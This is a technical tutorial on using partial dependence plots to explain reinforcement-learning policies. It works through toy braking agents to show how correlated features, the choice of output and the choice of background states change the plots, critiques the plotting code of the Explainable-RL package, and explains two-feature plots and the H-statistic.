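# Partial dependence plots for explaining reinforcement-learning policies, and how correlated features mislead them

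## What a partial dependence plot shows about a trained agent

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's output changes, on average, as one or two of its inputs change. It began in statistics as a way to examine prediction models too complicated to read directly, such as neural networks or large collections of decision trees. It also works for an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The model is then the agent's learned rule for acting or its estimate of future reward, and the inputs are quantities the agent measures in its surroundings. For example, the plot might show how hard a driving agent brakes, on average, at each distance from an obstacle.

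### The agent and its terms

At each time step the agent receives a *state*, which describes its situation, and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the *reward*. A state usually consists of several *state features*, each a single measured quantity, such as the velocity of an autonomous vehicle, an example from *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025).

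The *policy* is the learned rule that maps a state to an action or to probabilities over actions. Training aims for a policy that collects a large total of reward over time, and this total usually gives later rewards less weight:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. A *Q-value* is the agent's estimate of this total if it takes a particular action in a particular state and follows its policy afterwards. Some agents learn Q-values and pick the action with the highest one, while others adjust the policy directly. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) uses this division to sort the main algorithms.

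The *visited states* of a policy are the states an agent encounters when it follows that policy, weighted by how often it encounters them. A cautious agent and a reckless one driving the same road can have quite different visited states.

A toy agent, small enough to check by hand, makes all this concrete. It works the brake of a vehicle with an obstacle ahead. Its state has two features, the distance $d$ to the obstacle and the speed $v$, and each of them can be 1, 2 or 3. Its policy outputs a brake command

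$$f(d, v) = 0.5 + 0.2\,(v - d)$$

on a scale with no upper limit. The command is the action itself and not a probability. Only nine states are possible, so the whole policy fits in a table:

| | $v = 1$ | $v = 2$ | $v = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| $d = 2$ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| $d = 3$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

### The definition of partial dependence

The partial dependence of the brake command on distance is the policy's average command at each distance, taken over the three speeds. With the distance set to 1, the policy outputs 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 at the three speeds, which average to 0.7. The same calculation gives 0.5 at distance 2 and 0.3 at distance 3. Plotted against distance, these averages form a falling line, which shows that the agent brakes harder on average when it is near. Each extra unit of distance lowers the average command by 0.2.

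For a model with more inputs, let $S$ be the set of features to plot and $C$ the set of all the others. Partial dependence is the model's average output when the features in $S$ have fixed values $x_S$ and the features in $C$ vary as they do in the data:

$$PD_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{X_C}\big[f(x_S, X_C)\big]$$

Nobody knows the true distribution of $X_C$ in a realistic problem, so in practice a sample stands in for it:

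$$\widehat{PD}_S(x_S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(x_S, x_C^{(i)}\big)$$

The $n$ states in this sum are the *background sample*, and $x_C^{(i)}$ contains the values of the unplotted features in the $i$-th state. The textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* explains the formula as setting the plotted feature to the same value in every data point, keeping the other features unchanged, and averaging the predictions. For the braking agent, the background sample was the nine states in the table, each counted once.

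Friedman (2001) defined partial dependence in *Greedy function approximation*, a paper mostly about boosting, which builds one accurate prediction model out of many small decision trees. The resulting model is hard to interpret, and it can be plotted directly only if it has one or two input variables. Friedman therefore plotted the prediction against one or two variables at a time, averaging over the others. One of the paper's examples is a model, fitted to data on 13,317 garnets, that estimates a garnet's titanium content from its other chemical concentrations and the tectonic setting where collectors found it. The paper summarizes this model with a few partial dependence curves and surfaces for its three most influential inputs.

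Friedman considered the average a useful summary if the effect of the plotted features does not depend too strongly on the values of the others, and noted that even a whole collection of such plots can seldom describe a model completely. If the model is a sum of one part that uses only the plotted features and another that uses only the rest, partial dependence recovers the plotted part exactly, up to a constant. The braking agent's policy has this form, so its partial dependence on distance, $0.9 - 0.2d$, has the same $-0.2d$ term as the policy.

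### What changes when the model is a policy

Friedman's models were supervised, meaning that they learned from examples labelled with the right answer. Every garnet in the training data, for instance, came with its measured titanium content. The braking agent, like other reinforcement-learning agents, has no such labels and learns what to do from rewards. Partial dependence is still calculated the same way, since its formula contains no labels, but the resulting curve is harder to check. A reader can measure garnets to see whether titanium really varies with gallium as the model's curve suggests. A policy's curve describes a rule for acting, and there is no set of correct actions to compare it with.

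The agent's own actions also produce its data, and this difference matters more for the plot. A model's predictions about garnets don't change their chemistry. But when the braking agent brakes, the vehicle slows, which partly determines the combinations of distance and speed the agent meets next. Retraining the agent with a different reward would probably change which states it visits, even on the same road. So for an agent, the distribution of $X_C$ in the formula, which Friedman could take from the training data, depends partly on the policy under study. Beechey and colleagues include this dependence in their definitions. When they average a policy over features whose values are unknown, they weight each state by how often an agent following that policy is in it.

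In offline reinforcement learning, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, the agent learns only from a fixed record of experience that one or more other policies collected. The states in its training data can therefore differ from the states it visits. Whoever draws the plot has to decide which states go into the background sample and whether to plot an action, a probability or a Q-value.

### Interaction and correlation

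Feature interactions in the model and feature correlations in the data both make a partial dependence plot harder to interpret, and people easily confuse the two. *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, 2022) distinguishes them and treats them as the plot's two major shortcomings.

Features *interact* when the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. The braking agent has no interaction. Moving from distance 1 to distance 2 lowers the command by 0.2 at every speed, as any column of the table shows. Compare a different agent with the policy $0.1\,v\,(4 - d)$:

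| | $v = 1$ | $v = 2$ | $v = 3$ | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d = 1$ | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| $d = 2$ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $d = 3$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

For this agent, each extra unit of distance lowers the command by 0.1 at the lowest speed and by 0.3 at the highest. On average the command still falls by 0.2 per unit, as it does for the original agent, so the two curves for distance are parallel and a reader could not tell from them which agent has the interaction. A plot over both distance and speed would show the difference. Friedman found a strong interaction of this kind in the garnet model. The estimated titanium content hardly depended on gallium when zirconium was at its lowest, and the dependence grew as zirconium rose.

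*Correlation* describes which feature values occur together, regardless of how the policy uses them. Distance and speed are correlated if low speeds occur mostly at short distances. (Strictly, correlation refers to a straight-line relation, and Molnar treats it as a special case of dependence, which can take any shape.) An agent that drives well will produce this correlation itself, because it slows down as it approaches an obstacle. Suppose a log of the braking agent holds nine states, with speeds 1, 1 and 2 at distance 1; speeds 1, 2 and 3 at distance 2; and speeds 2, 3 and 3 at distance 3. Each distance and each speed occurs three times, but some pairings are now more common than others, and the correlation coefficient is about 0.67. The policy is the same as before and still has no interaction.

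### Marginal and conditional averaging

Once features are correlated, "average over the speeds" can mean two things. *Marginal averaging* uses all the sampled speeds, whatever distance the plot has fixed. *Conditional averaging* uses only the speeds that occur together with that distance. With the nine logged states as the background sample, they give:

| Distance | Speeds logged at this distance | Marginal average | Conditional average |
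|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 3 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

The marginal column is the partial dependence, and it matches the earlier result because the log still contains each speed equally often overall. This column uses the same mix of speeds in every row, so only distance can account for the differences between its rows. In the conditional column, the mix changes from row to row. At distance 1 the vehicle tends to be slow, and the agent brakes less at low speeds, so the average is below 0.70. If all nine combinations had occurred equally often, the two columns would match.

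Friedman considered conditional averaging but preferred marginal averaging, because the conditional average picks up apparent effects that come only from the association between features. Beechey and colleagues discuss an extreme case, a model that returns its first input and never uses its second. If the inputs are correlated, a conditional method still gives the second input some credit. The same thing happens in the braking example if the agent ignores speed and follows the policy $0.9 - 0.2d$. Averaging its commands conditionally at each speed in the log gives 0.63, 0.50 and 0.37 as speed rises, because higher speeds go with longer distances. The marginal average stays at 0.50, which is right if the question is what the policy responds to.

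However, the conditional average is the better tool for someone who can observe the distance but not the speed and wants the best guess at what the agent is about to do. For action probabilities, Beechey and colleagues prove that, among all policies that use only the known features, the conditional average has the smallest expected squared difference from the original policy. They mainly use conditional averaging for their own explanations. Their earlier conference paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), also favored it, on the grounds that state features are not independent in most problems. Marginal averaging also evaluates the policy at combinations of features that may never occur. The 0.70 in the table, for example, includes the command at distance 1 and speed 3, a state that never appears in the log. This does no harm here because the formula for $f$ is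 known and behaves the same way in all nine states, but there is no such guarantee for a trained neural network.

### Other ways of explaining an agent

Researchers have many other tools for explaining a trained agent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of actions, or the whole policy.

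Attribution, a common way to explain a single action, divides one output among the state features. SHAP, the best-known method, does this with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. At distance 1 and speed 3, the braking agent's command is 0.9, compared with an average of 0.5 over the nine states in its table. With marginal averaging, the Shapley values attribute 0.2 of the difference to the short distance and 0.2 to the high speed. These values explain the command in that one state and don't directly show what the agent would do at distance 2. A partial dependence plot shows the agent's average command at each distance, but it doesn't explain the command in any particular state.

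Policy summaries show people selected examples of the agent at work. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Saulières describes, uses Q-values to find the states where the choice of action matters most and shows each with the moments before and after it. These examples show how the agent's actions unfold over time, which a partial dependence plot does not. A surrogate model is a simpler model trained to imitate the policy. Half of the 34 surrogate works in the survey use decision trees. A surrogate can cover all the features at once, but it may imitate the policy poorly, whereas every point on a partial dependence plot comes from the original policy.

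Of the survey's four policy-level groups, partial dependence fits best under visual analysis of policies, the smallest, with 10 works against 88 for interpretable policies and their surrogates. Cheng and colleagues divide the field differently, into explanations at the level of features, states, training data and models, and partial dependence would belong to the feature level. Most of the feature-level methods they describe highlight regions of an image, typically a video game frame. Partial dependence is a poor fit for agents that take images as input, because a curve for the brightness of one pixel would mean little. It suits agents whose inputs are a modest number of named quantities with units.

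## Choosing the output to plot and the states to average over

The braking agent outputs one number, so its plot could only show the brake command. Most trained agents have more than one output that could be plotted. An actor-critic agent, for example, has one network that chooses actions (the actor) and another that estimates future reward (the critic), and partial dependence works on either. Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour from the outcomes of that behaviour and from predictions of those outcomes, and they criticize earlier explanations for confusing the three. In one of their examples, a vehicle turns right at a junction because a road sign points right. The road to the left is just as long, so the vehicle can expect the same total reward either way. The sign therefore affects the action at that junction but not the outcome.

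Trained agents show similar differences. *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied SHAP both to estimates of future reward and to the outputs of actors. The agents' inputs included several state variables and their rates of change. The rates of change mattered a great deal to both outputs, but for the actors they mattered much more than the variables' current values. A plot of the critic alone could have been misleading about what drove the actions.

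### Outputs that describe what the agent does

For an agent with a few discrete actions, the obvious output to plot is the probability of one of them. But probabilities saturate, so once an action is nearly certain, further changes in the state barely affect its probability.

Suppose the braking vehicle could only brake or coast, and braked with probability $\sigma(4(v-d))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The input to $\sigma$, here $4(v-d)$, is called the *logit*.

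| | $v=1$ | $v=2$ | $v=3$ | Average probability | Average logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d=1$ | 0.500 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.827 | 4 |
| $d=2$ | 0.018 | 0.500 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0 |
| $d=3$ | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.500 | 0.173 | −4 |

Moving from distance 2 to distance 1 raises the logit by 4 at every speed. The same move raises the probability by 0.482 at speed 2 but only by 0.018 at speed 3, where the agent was already almost sure to brake. So for the same agent, distance and speed interact on the probability scale but not on the logit scale. The average probability is the right choice for someone who wants to know how often the agent would brake. The average logit suits someone who wants to know how strongly distance pushes the agent towards braking, including in states where the push makes no practical difference. Converting the average logit into a probability doesn't give the average probability.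 An average logit of 4 converts to 0.982, while the average probability is 0.827.

With three or more actions, a single logit has no fixed meaning. Adding 100 to every action's logit in some state leaves all the probabilities there unchanged, so a network can have very different logits in two states where it behaves identically. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the difference between two actions' logits.

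When actions are continuous, the probability of any exact action is generally zero, so Beechey and colleagues explain the expected action instead. A common kind of policy draws each action from a bell curve whose width is fixed and whose centre depends on the state. The centre is the expected action, so it is the number to plot.

Continuous actions can cancel out when averaged. Close to an obstacle, a car might steer 30 degrees left in half of the background states and 30 degrees right in the other half, depending on where the gap is. Its average steering angle would be zero, the same as on an empty road, so the plot would show no effect from the obstacle. Averaging the size of the angle without its sign gives 30 degrees near the obstacle and zero on the empty road. Physical limits cause a smaller problem of the same kind. Brake commands of 0.2 and 1.8 average 1.0, but if the brake can't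 go beyond 1, the vehicle's actual braking averages 0.6, so the limit has to be applied before averaging.

Some agents have no probabilities to plot because they always take the *greedy* action, the one with the highest Q-value. For them, the natural measure of behaviour is the share of background states in which a given action is greedy. This share is easy to interpret, and one extreme Q-value can't distort it. But it doesn't reflect margins, so a state where braking has the highest Q-value by 0.01 counts as much as one where it does by 10. If many margins are small, retraining could change the curve a lot without much change in how well the agent drives.

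### Outputs that describe expected reward

A plot of a single action's Q-value usually reflects how good the situation is more than how good the action is compared with the alternatives. Suppose a braking agent has Q-values of 10 for braking and 4 for coasting when an obstacle is at distance 1, and 50 for braking and 51 for coasting when it is at distance 3. The agent prefers to brake at distance 1 and to coast at distance 3. But the Q-value of braking rises fivefold with distance, so a careless reader might conclude that the agent is keener to brake when the obstacle is far away.

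Subtracting one action's Q-value from the other's removes the part that both share. The difference between braking and coasting is 6 at distance 1 and −1 at distance 3, and its sign shows which action the agent would take. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so subtracting one partial dependence curve from the other gives the correct result if both used the same background sample. The size of the difference measures how much the choice matters in each state, so a few states with large differences can outweigh many with small ones in the average.

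The *state value* is the expected total reward from a state if the agent follows its policy. An actor-critic agent's critic often estimates it directly. For a Q-learning agent, the highest Q-value in the state is usually used instead. Plotting the state value shows which situations are predicted to go well for the agent, but not which action it takes. These predictions may be wrong. The climate study used the highest Q-value for its Q-learning agents and the largest action score for its actors. The largest score shows how high the top action scores without identifying the action.

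### Which states to average over

A supervised model's training data usually serves as its background sample. An agent has several candidate samples, and they can give different plots.

How much the curve for $d$ changes with the background sample depends on whether $v$ and $d$ interact in the policy. They don't interact in the original braking policy, $0.5 + 0.2(v-d)$, so a different sample moves the whole curve up or down and leaves its slope at −0.2. In the interacting policy, $0.1\,v\,(4-d)$, the slope is −0.1 times the average speed in the sample. If the states come from a cautious driver whose speed averages 1.2, the slope is −0.12. If they come from a reckless driver whose speed averages 2.8, it is −0.28, although both curves are correct averages of the same policy.

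Fresh rollouts (new runs of the finished policy) give the closest match to the states it visits. The agent should run with the same randomness it will have in use. Beechey and colleagues give a marginal formula that amounts to the partial dependence of an action probability over the visited states. Each time step counts once, so long episodes (complete runs from start to finish) count more than short ones. If safe episodes last 1,000 steps and crashes end an episode after 10, the states that lead to crashes contribute almost nothing to the average. Dividing each state's weight by the length of its episode gives every episode equal weight, which may be better for studying failures.

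Many algorithms keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience reused in training. The stored states are already collected, and the agent has learned from them, so the agent's outputs there are probably more reliable. But these states come from random exploration and from earlier versions of the policy, including poor ones. A plot averaged over the buffer therefore shows how the finished policy responds to states from its training.

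Start states are the right sample for questions about the first decision in an episode. The average state value over them is also the expected total reward of an episode, which training tries to increase. But start states can cover a very narrow range. If the braking vehicle always starts at distance 3 and speed 3, the sample contains only one speed, and the interacting policy's curve falls from 0.9 to 0.3 instead of from 0.6 to 0.2.

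A uniform grid weights every combination of feature values equally. It needs no data and gives a repeatable result, but it counts rare states as heavily as common ones and includes combinations that can't occur.

Averaging over data from another policy, such as logs of human drivers, shows what the agent would do in the situations those drivers encounter. This is useful before deployment, when a company wants to know how a new agent would respond to the traffic its current system meets. The same data can also serve as a shared sample for comparing two agents, so that any gap between their curves comes from the policies. If each agent's curve were averaged over its own rollouts, the gap could also come from differences in the states.

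### How many states are enough

In a simulator it is easy to collect 10,000 states, but they may contain much less information than the number suggests. A vehicle at distance 50 in one time step will be at about 49 in the next. If the correlation between a quantity's values at successive steps is $\rho$ and fades by the same factor with every further step, $n$ states pin down its average about as well as

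$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.99$, 10,000 states are worth about 50. Features that stay constant for a whole episode, such as the vehicle's load, are worse still, because ten episodes contain only ten values however long they last. Error bars that treat each step as a separate observation will therefore be too narrow. Resampling whole episodes gives more honest ones.

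In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024) tested how large a background sample KernelSHAP needs. KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values and also fills in features from background states. Running each agent for 10 episodes gave them 10,000 states in tasks with simulated walking and swimming robots and about 1,700 in a lunar landing task. They reduced these pools to between 1 and 100 states and compared the resulting SHAP values with those from 1,000 states. With random sampling, the error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a sample of $N$ states, and as few as five states met their standard for an acceptable error.

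Five would be a risky number for a partial dependence plot. The experiment measured the error from thinning a pool of states, and its reference values came from pools of only 10 episodes, so it doesn't show whether 10 episodes are enough. Replacing the pool with cluster centres, each the average of a group of similar states, gave smaller errors than random sampling. For a plot over visited states, each centre would need a weight equal to the number of states in its group. A centre can also be a state that never occurs. For example, if a feature is 1 when a door is open and 0 when it is shut, its value at a centre may be 0.4.

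### Agents that use their history

Some agents act on past observations as well as the current one. A frame-stacked agent takes the last few observations as its input, and a recurrent agent's network carries memory from one step to the next. For both, changing a feature only in the current observation makes it inconsistent with the earlier ones.

Suppose a braking agent has no speed sensor and receives the last two distances instead. In a background state with distances 3 and then 2, the vehicle is closing in by 1 unit per step. Changing only the current distance to 1 doubles the implied speed, so a plot of "distance" would partly show the effect of speed. Setting both distances to 1 implies that the vehicle has stopped. Shifting the pair to 2 and 1 preserves the speed, and most readers would probably assume the plot was made this way.

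For a recurrent agent, the simplest approach is to save the memory along with each logged state and treat it as one more unplotted feature. The plot then shows the response to a sudden change in the plotted feature, after a history that doesn't match the new value. Another option is to change the plotted feature throughout the recorded episode and rerun the network on the whole sequence, so that the memory adjusts. This takes more computation and shows the response to a lasting change. Clearing the memory before each query is a mistake because the agent would treat every state as the beginning of an episode, unless the background sample consists of start states.

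### Averaging first or choosing first

Plotting an agent's preferred action requires averaging over states and picking the best action, and the order of these steps matters. For example, suppose an agent steers left or right around an obstacle. The table below gives its Q-values in four speed bins at one fixed distance. The last two columns give the average with equal weights and the average when the fourth bin has 1% of the visits and the other three share the rest.

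| | Bins 1 to 3 (each) | Bin 4 | Equal weights | Bin 4 at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(left) | 5 | 10 | 6.25 | 5.05 |
| Q(right) | 6 | 2 | 5.00 | 5.96 |
| Higher | right | left | left | right |

If the plot shows the action with the higher average, weighting the bins equally gives left, although the agent would steer right in three of the four bins. The visit weights give right. They don't remove the problem entirely, because right leads by 1 in each of the first three bins and trails by 8 in the fourth. Once the fourth bin has more than one ninth of the visits, the plot switches to left, even if the agent steers right almost 89% of the time.

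The averaged Q-values show which single action the agent's own estimates would rate best for a driver who knows the distance but can't see the speed. With equal weights, this driver would expect 6.25. The agent's average is 7, because it sees the speed and can choose separately in each bin. To describe the agent's own behaviour, one has to pick the greedy action in each state first and then plot how often each action is chosen. The action "right" is chosen in 75% of the bins, or in 99% of the visits.

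### The explainable_rl package

Explainable-RL is an open-source Python package for pricing and other business decisions. It trains an agent on a company's past pricing data and provides partial dependence plots. The tabular agent divides each feature into bins and stores a separate Q-value for every combination of bins and action. The environment module, *explainable_rl.environments.strategic_pricing*, uses 10 bins per feature by default, so with four features and one action, the table has 100,000 entries.

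For each bin of the plotted feature, the plotting code in *explainable_rl.explainability.pdp* takes the unweighted mean of each action's Q-values over a uniform grid of the other features' bins, then plots the action with the highest mean. The agent itself, in *explainable_rl.agents.td*, picks the action with the highest Q-value in its current state. For the steering agent above, the plot would show left even though the agent mostly steered right.

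Unvisited entries add a second distortion. The base class in *explainable_rl.foundation.agent* creates the Q-table as a sparse array, which stores only the entries that training has written. The plotting code converts it to a full array with zeros everywhere else, and those zeros then count as estimates in the mean. Suppose the other features have 100 combinations. Training has tried a low price in 60 of them, with a Q-value of 5 each time, and a high price in 40, with a Q-value of 6 each time. The mean is 3.0 for the low price and 2.4 for the high price. The plot therefore shows the low price because training tried it more often, even though every estimate for the high price is better. If the rewards are negative, the zeros instead make rarely tried actions look best.

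This is likely to be common, because the package limits random exploration to actions that the historical data contains for the current state. The documentation, *explainable_rl.explainability package*, lists a function that checks whether training has visited a cell in the SHAP module, but none in the partial dependence module. CityLearn, a package for controlling energy use in buildings, has a safer default. Every entry in its Q-table starts as "not a number", so an ordinary mean over untried entries fails visibly. Skipping those entries only partly solves the problem, because each action's mean would then cover a different set of states.

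The Explainable-RL plot does give some warning of sparse data, through two sets of bars behind the line, labelled "total" and "greedy". The total bar counts the samples in each bin of the plotted feature, and the greedy bar counts those in which the agent took the plotted action, whether or not that action had the highest Q-value. A short greedy bar means that the agent had little experience of taking that action in that bin. But the bars don't affect the line, and they can't show that most of a bin's samples came from a narrow range of the other features' values. The code also computes the standard deviation of the Q-values behind each point, which would help here, but doesn't plot it.

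The samples are training updates. In *explainable_rl.agents.q_learner*, the count for an entry rises by one whenever training changes its Q-value, so it includes random exploration and the choices of partly trained policies. Whether these counts can replace visit counts depends on the task. Training episodes start from randomly chosen rows of the historical data. In the single-step environment, *explainable_rl.environments.strategic_pricing_prediction*, each episode ends after one action, so the agent's choices don't affect which states it encounters. Counts summed over all actions are then reasonable weights because they approximate how often each state occurs in the data.

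In the multi-step environment, *explainable_rl.environments.strategic_pricing_suggestion*, only the last state feature changes when an episode continues, and it is set to the action just taken. The agent's choices therefore affect which states come next, so fresh rollouts are a better source of weights. Extra steps within an episode add no new values of the other features, so the number of episodes matters more than the number of steps.

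Anyone who adds weights to the package's plot must also choose which counts to use. Partial dependence sums the counts for the other features' values over all bins of the plotted feature, then uses the same weights at every bin. Using only the counts within each plotted bin produces a conditional average instead of a marginal one.

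## Building a two-feature plot step by step

In its original form the braking agent has only two features, so a plot over both would just reproduce its table, with nothing left to average. Suppose, then, that the vehicle also senses whether the road is wet. To keep the arithmetic short, let distance be far or near and speed slow or fast. The new policy gives these brake commands:

| | Far, slow | Far, fast | Near, slow | Near, fast |
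|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Wet road | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The background sample contains each of the eight states once.

### The procedure and its cost

1. Choose the output and the two features to plot.
2. Choose a list of grid values for each feature.
3. For each pair of grid values, copy the whole background sample and overwrite both features in every copied state.
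4. Recompute any other feature that depends on the overwritten ones.
5. Query the agent on every altered state, store the outputs, and average them.
6. Draw the averages as a heat map, which colours each cell by its value, or as a contour plot, whose lines join points with equal values.

For the near and fast cell, step 3 makes all eight states near and fast but leaves their roads alone. Four roads are dry and four are wet, so the policy outputs 0.9 four times and 1.1 four times, and the cell's value is 1.0. The full plot has four cells:

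| | Slow | Fast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Near | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Every cell should use the same background states. If each cell had its own random sample, one cell might get more wet roads than its neighbour, and the difference would look like an effect of distance or speed.

The number of policy queries is the number of grid cells times the number of background states. A 20 by 20 grid with 1,000 states takes 400,000 queries, compared with 20,000 for a single-feature plot with 20 grid values. The queries require no steps in the environment, and a neural network can process thousands of them at once, so one plot is usually quick to compute. Plotting every pair takes longer, since ten features form 45 pairs and require 18 million queries. Halving the number of grid values per feature cuts the number of queries for two-feature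 plots to a quarter.

*Woodelf++* (2026) presents an algorithm for one- and two-feature plots of decision-tree ensembles that is faster than the naive method, which computes each plotted value separately. The algorithm relies on the structure of the trees, so it doesn't help with a neural network policy.

### Grid values

Grid values can be equally spaced or follow the quantiles of the background sample, which divide its states into groups of equal size. Suppose a vehicle is usually within 20 metres of an obstacle but occasionally 200 metres away. With twenty equally spaced values from 0 to 200 metres, only two would be below 20 metres, whereas with quantiles most would be. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) repeats earlier advice to prefer quantiles.

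Rare states can be the important ones for an agent, though. If the vehicle seldom gets within 2 metres of anything, a quantile grid may have no values below that distance, and someone investigating collisions should add a few by hand. Quantiles can also repeat. A vehicle that is stationary in 30% of its states has a speed of zero at about six of 20 quantiles, so the grid has fewer distinct values. The gaps between quantiles also vary, so the heat map's cells should have their true widths.

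Alibi, an open-source Python package for explaining models, uses equal steps between grid points. Its documentation page, Seldon's *PartialDependence*, describes options to leave out the extremes of a feature's range, where estimates are less reliable, and to supply custom grid values. If a feature has no more distinct values than the requested number of grid points, the package uses those values as the grid. That is the right choice for a gear or a count of nearby vehicles, since a query about gear 2.5 would be meaningless.

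For a feature with unordered categories, step 3 assigns the same category to every background state. Many agents receive a category as several inputs, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the rest, and these inputs have to change together. A contour plot is unsuitable because it would draw values between categories, so it is better to draw a separate curve or panel for each category.

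### Features that depend on each other

Designers often give an agent quantities calculated from other inputs. A braking agent might receive distance, speed and the time to collision, which is distance divided by speed. A background state with distance 3 and speed 1 has a time to collision of 3. If the plot changes the distance to 1 and the speed to 3, the time to collision should become one third. Leaving it at 3 would give the policy contradictory inputs, in which the obstacle is closer and the vehicle faster but the collision is no sooner.

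The safest approach is to overwrite the raw measurements and rerun the code that prepares the agent's inputs. This code may also rescale the inputs, for instance by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. The grid can then stay in metres and metres per second, provided the rescaling uses the finished agent's constants. Some derived features also depend on quantities outside the plot. Stopping distance, for example, depends on speed and on whether the road is wet, so it must be calculated separately for every background state.

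To plot a derived feature, you also have to decide which underlying features to change. For example, a time to collision of 2 could mean distance 2 at speed 1 or distance 6 at speed 3. In a plot over time to collision and speed, you can set the distance to their product, but in a plot over time to collision alone, you have to choose whether to change distance or speed to produce each value.

### Colours and data points

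A light-to-dark colour scale is easy to read for an action probability or a brake command. The difference between two Q-values is zero where the agent's preference switches, so it suits a scale with a neutral colour at zero and a different colour on each side. Rainbow scales can make smooth changes look like boundaries.

Plots that will be compared need the same colour limits. Most plotting software stretches the scale to fit each plot's range, so an agent whose command varies from 0.49 to 0.51 can look the same as one whose command varies from 0.2 to 1.0. If one extreme cell takes up most of the scale, it's better to cap the scale and label the cap than to lose the detail in the other cells.

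*Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* includes a two-feature example that estimates whether a penguin is female from its bill length and depth, with dots marking the birds in the data. Plotting an agent's background states as dots on the heat map lets a reader see which cells have states nearby, even if the plot does not hide the cells that have none.

### Separating interaction from single-feature effects

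The four-cell plot combines the effect of distance, the effect of speed and their interaction. To isolate the interaction, subtract both single-feature values from each cell and add back the overall average $\bar f$, which the two subtractions have removed twice:

$$r(x_j, x_k) = PD_{jk}(x_j, x_k) - PD_j(x_j) - PD_k(x_k) + \bar f$$

The single-feature values are 0.3 for far, 0.7 for near, 0.3 for slow and 0.7 for fast. For near and fast, the residual is 1.0 − 0.7 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.1. It is also 0.1 for far and slow, and −0.1 in the other two cells. When the obstacle is near and the vehicle fast, the policy brakes 0.4 harder than we would expect from the other three cells. This extra braking also raises the averages for "near" and "fast", so the subtraction spreads the 0.4 over all four cells as 0.1 each, with alternating signs, even though the policy seems to do something special in only one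 of them.

In this example, the row and column averages of the plot equal the single-feature partial dependence because the sample is balanced. They can differ if speed is correlated with road condition, as it would be for a vehicle that slows down in the rain. Running the procedure again for each feature alone is safer and takes 20,000 queries per feature.

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, turned the residuals into a single number, the H-statistic. After shifting each partial dependence function so that its average over the data is zero, they compute

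$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[PD_{jk}(x_j^{(i)}, x_k^{(i)}) - PD_j(x_j^{(i)}) - PD_k(x_k^{(i)})\big]^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} PD_{jk}(x_j^{(i)}, x_k^{(i)})^2}$$

$H^2$ is the sum of the squared residuals divided by the total variation in the two-feature plot. For the braking agent, all four cells have equal weight, so one term per cell is enough. The squared residuals sum to 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. The shifted cell values are −0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.5, and their squares sum to 0.36. $H^2$ is 0.04 / 0.36 = 0.11, so the interaction accounts for 11% of the variation in the plot. $H$ itself is 0.33, so comparing published values requires checking whether they are squared.

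The sums run over the background states, each with its own distance and speed. With 1,000 distinct pairs of values, the exact two-feature calculation takes a million queries. Assigning each state to the nearest grid cell is usually good enough and reuses the 400,000 outputs already stored.

### When the H-statistic is misleading

A small denominator can make a trivial interaction look strong. Suppose a plot over two unimportant features has the values 0.501, 0.499, 0.499 and 0.501. Both single-feature curves are flat, so all the variation comes from the interaction and $H^2$ is 1, although the brake command never changes by more than 0.002. Friedman and Popescu note that $H^2$ need not reflect how much an interaction matters to the model as a whole, and suggest dividing by the variation of the model's full output to focus on influential interactions. This lowers the braking agent's score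 only from 0.11 to 0.10, because distance and speed account for most of the variation in its commands. The trivial interaction's score would drop from 1 to about 0.00001.

Correlation can also shrink the denominator of $H^2$. In the original braking policy, $0.5 + 0.2(v-d)$, speed raises the command and distance lowers it, so their effects partly cancel when they rise together. The denominator is 0.48 over the nine equally weighted states of that policy's table, but only 0.16 over the nine logged states, where distance and speed are correlated. The policy has no interaction, so $H^2$ is zero in both cases. If the policy had a weak interaction with residuals of the same size in both samples, $H^2$ would be about three times as high for the log as for the table.

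Friedman and Popescu also use a version of the statistic that measures whether a feature interacts with any other, which helps in choosing the pairs to plot. They tested it on artificial data with 100 input variables, eight of which affected the outcome. It indicated that five variables interacted with others. Pairwise and three-way versions of the statistic then showed that three of the five interacted jointly and the other two only with each other.

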